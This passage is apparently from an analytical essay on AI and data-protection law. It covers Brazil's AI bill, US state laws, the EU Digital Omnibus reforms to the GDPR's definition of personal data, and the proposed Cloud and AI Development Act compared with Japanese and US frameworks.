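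Like the EU AI Act, the bill sorts systems by risk. It would prohibit some uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and place extra duties on high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. It would also prohibit autonomous weapons, whereas the EU AI Act does not cover military systems.

The bill would give everyone affected by an AI system the right to know that they are dealing with one, and it confirms their existing rights under the LGPD. People affected by high-risk systems could also demand an explanation, contest the result and have a human review it. The right to human review would partly restore what the president vetoed in 2019. But it is limited by the "state of the art in technological development", so a company could perhaps argue that meaningful human review of its system was not technically feasible.

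The bill would mostly exempt research and development done before a system reaches the market, provided the developer complies with data protection and certain other laws. The LGPD would therefore remain the main constraint on a company that scrapes profiles to train an unreleased model.

Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, and its AI bill would overlap most in their assessments. The LGPD provides for assessments of how processing affects people's data, and the bill would require assessments of how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. In *Insights into Brazil's AI Bill and its Interaction with Data Protection Law*, a guest post that FPF published without endorsing, Mendonça and Rielli (2023) report that the head of Brazil's data protection authority wanted to harmonise the two. Bruno Bioni, a director of Data Privacy Brasil, suggested that work on one assessment could be used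 in the other.

The authority, the ANPD, would have a larger role than most of its European counterparts have under the AI Act. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Brazil* explains that it would coordinate a network of existing regulators, including the central bank and the health agency, and would supervise any AI that no other regulator covered. If a system used personal data, the ANPD would be the main regulator or share that role. In 2024, senators dropped an earlier plan for a single central authority, which suited businesses that preferred to answer to their own sector's regulator.

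Since March 2026, the ANPD has also been responsible for enforcing the Digital ECA, a children's online safety law that Brazil passed in 2025. In her January 2026 essay for the Future of Privacy Forum, Zanfir-Fortuna points out that the law applies to products minors are likely to access. A general chatbot could easily meet that test even if its maker never intended it for children. Providers must build in safety by design and by default, maintain an age-rating policy and keep checking their content against it.

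She warns in the same essay that new digital laws compete with data protection for staff, money and attention. Her general warning fits Brazil well, where one authority will be responsible for privacy, children's safety and coordinating AI oversight if the AI bill passes.

The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, which did not vote on it in 2025. According to CMS, the lower house is still reviewing the bill, has no official timetable and may amend it.

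### US states: opt-outs and separate AI laws

Other FPF staff, not Zanfir-Fortuna, track US state law. At least 19 states have general privacy laws. Unlike the GDPR, most of these laws let a company use ordinary personal data without a lawful ground, but the company must tell people what it does with their data and let them opt out of certain uses, such as targeted advertising. Many states also let people opt out of profiling that leads to significant decisions, such as those on credit or housing.

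US state privacy laws generally exclude information that people have made available to the general public. California's does, so a Californian's public profile would be about as open to an AI developer as an Indian's. India's act defines personal data broadly, as the GDPR does, but then excludes much of the data that AI developers want. On this point India is closer to California than to the EU, which complicates Zanfir-Fortuna's picture of other countries adopting the GDPR's definition of personal data.

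State AI laws mostly cover what the privacy laws leave out, including discrimination, disclosure and the safety of the largest models. Colorado's 2024 act came closest to the EU model, with duties for companies that develop or use high-risk systems, but the legislature postponed it in 2025 before any of it applied. California has required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. The two kinds of law overlap in California, where the privacy regulator used its powers under the privacy law to write rules on automated decisions. Companies that already make significant decisions this way must comply from January 2027. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

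### The forecast of three speeds

In January 2025 Zanfir-Fortuna published a Future of Privacy Forum forecast that AI legislation would move at three speeds that year, with moderation in Asia-Pacific, implementation in Europe and acceleration in Latin America. She wrote the text on Europe, and her colleagues wrote the rest. Josh Lee Kok Thong expected "slight regulatory fatigue" in Asia-Pacific, especially in Japan, Singapore, China and Australia, which he thought would work on tools for testing AI and tracing the origin of content. Maria Badillo wrote that Brazil was getting closer to adopting a comprehensive law in 2025, and that Chile, Colombia and Argentina had introduced similar proposals.

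Asia-Pacific legislatures were more active on AI than the forecast suggested. South Korea's parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, a few weeks before the forecast appeared, and it took effect in January 2026. It places duties on "high-impact" systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, and requires labels on generated content. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025. Vietnam passed one in December 2025 that, like South Korea's, sorts systems by risk, and it has applied since March 2026.

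Lee's predictions were more accurate for the countries he named. Japan's law promotes AI and places few duties on companies. Australia dropped its plan for mandatory rules on high-risk AI in December 2025, and Singapore has no general AI law. China began requiring labels on AI-generated content in September 2025, in line with his prediction of work on provenance. South Korea's law is also milder than its scope suggests. Fines are at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and there is a grace period of at least a year before the government imposes any. Most of these laws are moderate in strictness, as Lee predicted, but "moderation" poorly describes the number of countries that passed them.

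Brazil's AI bill had momentum, as Badillo said, because the Senate had just passed it, but the lower house did not pass it in 2025. South Korea and Vietnam adopted laws with risk categories like the EU's before Brazil did, although FPF had expected a slowdown in their region.

The EU applied the first parts of the AI Act on time in 2025. Zanfir-Fortuna also expected the necessary technical standards to arrive "within the next 18 months or so", or by about July 2026. The standards were late, and the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules that depended on them.

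## 2026: the EU changes its own model

Until late 2025, Zanfir-Fortuna could treat the EU side of her comparisons as largely fixed. The European Commission had reviewed the GDPR in 2024 and recommended better guidance and enforcement rather than changes to the text. In January 2025, two Commission officials, one of them on a panel she moderated, said at a Brussels conference that they had no plans to amend the law. Ten months later, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that includes major changes to the GDPR.

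In her January 2026 forecast for the Future of Privacy Forum, Zanfir-Fortuna argued that two of these changes would eventually affect privacy laws around the world. One would add AI-specific provisions to a law that had treated all technologies alike, and the other would narrow the definition of personal data. She expected the effects abroad "in the years to come", so the events of 2026 can't confirm or refute her forecast.

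### Rules that name AI

The Commission's draft would add Article 88c, which would recognise legitimate interests as a lawful ground for using personal data to develop and operate AI systems, unless another law requires consent. A separate exception would let developers process some sensitive data, such as health information. Zanfir-Fortuna thinks AI is also a reason for less obvious amendments, including a new definition of scientific research.

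AI developers in Europe already rely on legitimate interests, so Article 88c might change little in practice. But it would treat companies differently depending on the tools they use. A shop that predicts customers' spending with a neural network could cite an article written for AI, while a competitor making the same predictions with a simple formula would have to rely on the general rule, even if the risk to customers were identical.

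Mentioning AI explicitly would be a major change for the GDPR, though less of one for privacy law worldwide. China's privacy law has mentioned AI since 2021, and its Article 62 requires the Cyberspace Administration to write special rules for it. The EU, however, would mention AI to make data easier to use.

### Coded hospital records and the SRB ruling

The new definition of personal data follows a court case involving the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks. The SRB had asked shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for their views. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which could not tell who had written them.

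In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. That depends on whether the holder has a means of identifying the person that it is reasonably likely to use. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) could identify the people who had sent it comments, so it still had to tell them that Deloitte would receive those comments. White & Case (2026) contrasts this with the Court's earlier *Breyer* ruling, which led firms to treat large amounts of coded information as personal data.

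Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes, keeps the key and sends the records to an AI developer that cannot identify anyone. The hospital still holds personal data, because it has the key. To share the records, it needs a lawful ground and an exception for health data, and it must tell patients who will receive them.

After the SRB ruling, an authority would ask what other data the developer holds and whether the developer could realistically match that data to the records. If it could not, the GDPR would not apply to the developer's use of the records. Patients could not demand that the developer delete their records, and it would have no GDPR duty to report a leak, although its contract with the hospital might require both. The Commission's draft gives the same result in this simple case.

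Under the draft, if the developer published the records and an insurer matched them to its own claims files, they would become personal data only for the insurer. Zanfir-Fortuna points out that the developer would be outside the GDPR even when it published them. By contrast, the Court held in a 2023 case on vehicle identification numbers that data can also become personal, indirectly, for a company that makes it available to someone who can identify the person.

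She is therefore right that the draft does more than write the SRB ruling into law. She adds that it would leave authorities little room to apply the Court's test case by case. The draft would also partly return to the approach some authorities took before the GDPR, when they judged identifiability from the data holder's point of view.

### The case for the changes

Mark Leiser, a legal scholar who writes on technology, defends the Commission's draft. In *Regulating the Regulator* (2026), he argues that the European Data Protection Board has gradually extended the GDPR's reach through guidance and opinions, and that legislators should decide where the law begins to apply. A company needs to know whether the law applies before it starts a project, because every other duty depends on that. If the Board's next opinion could turn a securely coded dataset into personal data, he argues, firms will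 be less willing to build models in Europe with European data.

His argument is strongest for a company like the developer above, which has no key and no interest in finding out who the patients are. Full GDPR duties would be expensive for it and might do little for the patients. Some duties would also be hard to carry out, because the company cannot easily find one patient's record without being able to identify the patient.

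The draft may not make the law more certain. In a joint opinion reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor said that defining what personal data is *not* was "likely to increase legal uncertainty". They have an interest in the outcome, since the draft would curb their influence, but their concern is reasonable. The same file could be personal data for one company but not for another, and its status could change when a company bought another database or matching software improved. The developer might know its own obligations, but patients would find it much harder to tell which companies had obligations to them.

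### What happens to countries that copied the GDPR

Robert McGruer of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, shares Zanfir-Fortuna's worry about other countries, although he supports the Commission's reforms. In *Privacy, AI and the need for a coherent global baseline*, he warns that the reforms could leave countries that worked hard to emulate the GDPR "out of step". He fears another long period in which the rest of the world catches up, and wants other governments to adopt the new approach to coded data quickly.

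For example, a multinational hospital group could send coded records to a developer in the EU. The developer would have no GDPR duties, but a country with the old definition might still treat the same file as personal data. The group would then need two sets of contracts and procedures. McGruer sees this as a reason for the other country to change its law, while anyone who values the broad definition would see it as a reason for the EU to keep it.

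Zanfir-Fortuna does not explain how the change would spread. A government under pressure from its own AI companies could cite the EU as a precedent. The change could also spread through the EU's adequacy decisions. If the EU lowered its own standard, countries it now judges adequate could presumably lower theirs without losing that status.

Courts could also act before legislatures do. The SRB ruling interpreted the existing definition, so a judge in a country with similar wording could adopt the Court's reasoning without any amendment. The narrower reading might then spread even if the Digital Omnibus failed. The common baseline was also never complete; India, for example, exempts public data.

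### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

None of the GDPR changes is law as of December 2026. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that this should happen in February. Parliament has more than 1,000 amendments to deal with, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*.

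The governments changed the Commission's text several times. Their February draft removed the new definitions of personal data and scientific research, along with the changes to Article 22 on automated decisions. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed these deletions in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In March, business federations from 11 countries warned in a joint statement, B9+ (2026), that the deletions put the package's main simplifications at risk. Governments also disagreed. In comments compiled by the Council of the EU (2026), Austria welcomed the decision to keep the old definition of personal data, while Sweden wanted to keep discussing a new one.

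*EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) reports that the article on AI and legitimate interests was also gone by the May draft. The September draft restored it. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, reported that the September draft also stated that coded data is not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. The general definition of personal data did not change.

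White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* confirms that the October position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds an amendment on coded data. Rijo nevertheless describes the result as a "relative definition of personal data". The hospital's AI developer could therefore still end up outside the GDPR, through a separate article. The governments have rejected the amendment Zanfir-Fortuna thought would matter most for other countries, but they may have kept much of its effect.

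The rules that name AI survived more visibly. Max Schrems's privacy group noyb claims that the Council's text would make processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, which its *AI* (2026) calls "digital expropriation". *«Απλούστευση» με τίμημα τα δικαιώματά μας* (2026), an equally hostile account by the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, seems to contradict that reading. It explains that under the Council's text AI development is not automatically a legitimate interest, and that companies must still pass the GDPR's usual test.

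ΕΕΛΛΑΚ raises a better objection, asking why the article was included if the old conditions still apply. It fears that authorities and courts will take the article as a signal to favour AI companies when they weigh the interests.

The Council also kept an exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI datasets by accident. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting such data and would have to delete any they found, but could keep it under safeguards if removing it was technically impossible or took clearly disproportionate effort. Developers might use the exception routinely if European authorities accepted OpenAI's argument in Canada that removing such data is not feasible once a model is trained.

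### CADA and the "AI first" principle

In early June 2026, with the Digital Omnibus still under negotiation, the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA). It has two aims, to make Europe more competitive in cloud computing and AI and to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. Zanfir-Fortuna's analysis, the Future of Privacy Forum's *CADA*, concentrates on competitiveness, which she thought had received too little attention. She calls the proposal "a genuine shift" because it would mainly oblige governments to help AI along:

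- Every member state would have to adopt a national cloud and AI strategy within a year of the law's entry into force.
- Every member state would have to set up Centres for AI, which would help smaller companies and public bodies adopt the technology.
- Governments and the Commission would have to find enough computing power, within available capacity, for designated "frontier AI priority projects". At least three member states would have to take part in each project.
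- Every member state would have to designate at least one zone with faster permits for data centres within six months.
- National strategies would have to include measures to give AI developers access to high-quality data.

The duty to provide data connects CADA to the dispute over the GDPR. Zanfir-Fortuna notes that where the proposal refers simply to "data", it includes personal data. For instance, CADA would promote the reuse of health data for medical AI, with technology that protects privacy. A hospital could then face pressure from its government to share coded records, but the GDPR would still determine whether the hospital may share them and what obligations the developer has to the patients.

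The "AI first" principle comes from an October 2025 speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. She said that whenever a company or public office faces a new challenge, "the first question must always be: how can AI help?" The Centres for AI and the national strategies would both have to follow the principle. Zanfir-Fortuna objects that nobody has properly defined it. CADA's explanatory text refers to a definition in an earlier Commission strategy, but that strategy mentions only an "AI first *policy*", which it does not clearly define either. As it stands, an official could probably satisfy the principle by considering AI and deciding against it.

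### The comparison with Japan and the United States

Zanfir-Fortuna finds that this part of CADA resembles two 2025 frameworks, Japan's AI Promotion Act and America's AI Action Plan from the White House. The table shows the parallels she draws.

| | CADA, Titles II and III | America's AI Action Plan | Japan's AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Proposed EU law | Executive policy | Statute |
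| Significant duties on companies | Virtually none | Virtually none | Virtually none |
| Compulsory national AI planning | Yes | No parallel cited | Yes |
| Faster permits for data centres | Yes | Yes | No parallel cited |
| Government as a leading user of AI | Yes | Yes | No parallel cited |
| Computing power for start-ups and researchers | Yes | Yes | No parallel cited |
| Data for AI training | Yes | Yes | No parallel cited |

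She supports the American parallels with page references, but cites only one article of the Japanese act, on national planning. The resemblance to Japan is closer than her evidence suggests. The act also requires the national government to promote shared computing facilities and datasets, and to use AI in its own administration. Companies must cooperate with government measures, but the act sets no penalties for those that don't.

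She concludes that the EU is adding AI promotion "on top of an AI safety law", whereas the other two frameworks have no such law. She suggests that Europeans may accept the promotion measures more readily for that reason. This is plausible, but she words it cautiously and offers no evidence for it.

### How far the comparison holds

The three texts differ greatly in legal force. Japan's act binds its government now. The Action Plan recommends steps to federal agencies, and a president can drop it at any time. CADA binds nobody yet, and the Digital Omnibus shows how much governments can change a Commission proposal within a year. Zanfir-Fortuna acknowledges that the frameworks are "different in nature", but a reader could still conclude that the EU had already made the change.

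She also says that she is analysing mainly one half of CADA. The finding that companies have almost no duties applies only to Titles II and III. Elsewhere, the proposal sets security levels for cloud services that public bodies buy. A provider seeking the higher levels could not let foreign companies train AI on data generated by the use of its service. She reports this significant restriction on business in her section on sovereignty.

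The American side is less complete. The Action Plan is a federal document, so the comparison leaves out the duties that state laws place on companies, such as California's safety rules for the most advanced models.

The US federal government also began to control the release of new models in June 2026, the month CADA appeared. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing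 in practice.

Zanfir-Fortuna compared CADA with a plan from 2025. Events that were still unfolding, and that she could hardly have taken fully into account, weaken the contrast she draws at the end. The United States now also combines promotion with control, but the control comes from state laws and executive decisions rather than one general AI law. The US government has also forced a leading company to withdraw its models, which the EU has never done under the AI Act.

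CADA is still a proposal in December 2026, and both Parliament and the Council must approve it. If it passed quickly, governments could be drawing up their "AI first" strategies before the AI Act's postponed high-risk rules took effect.
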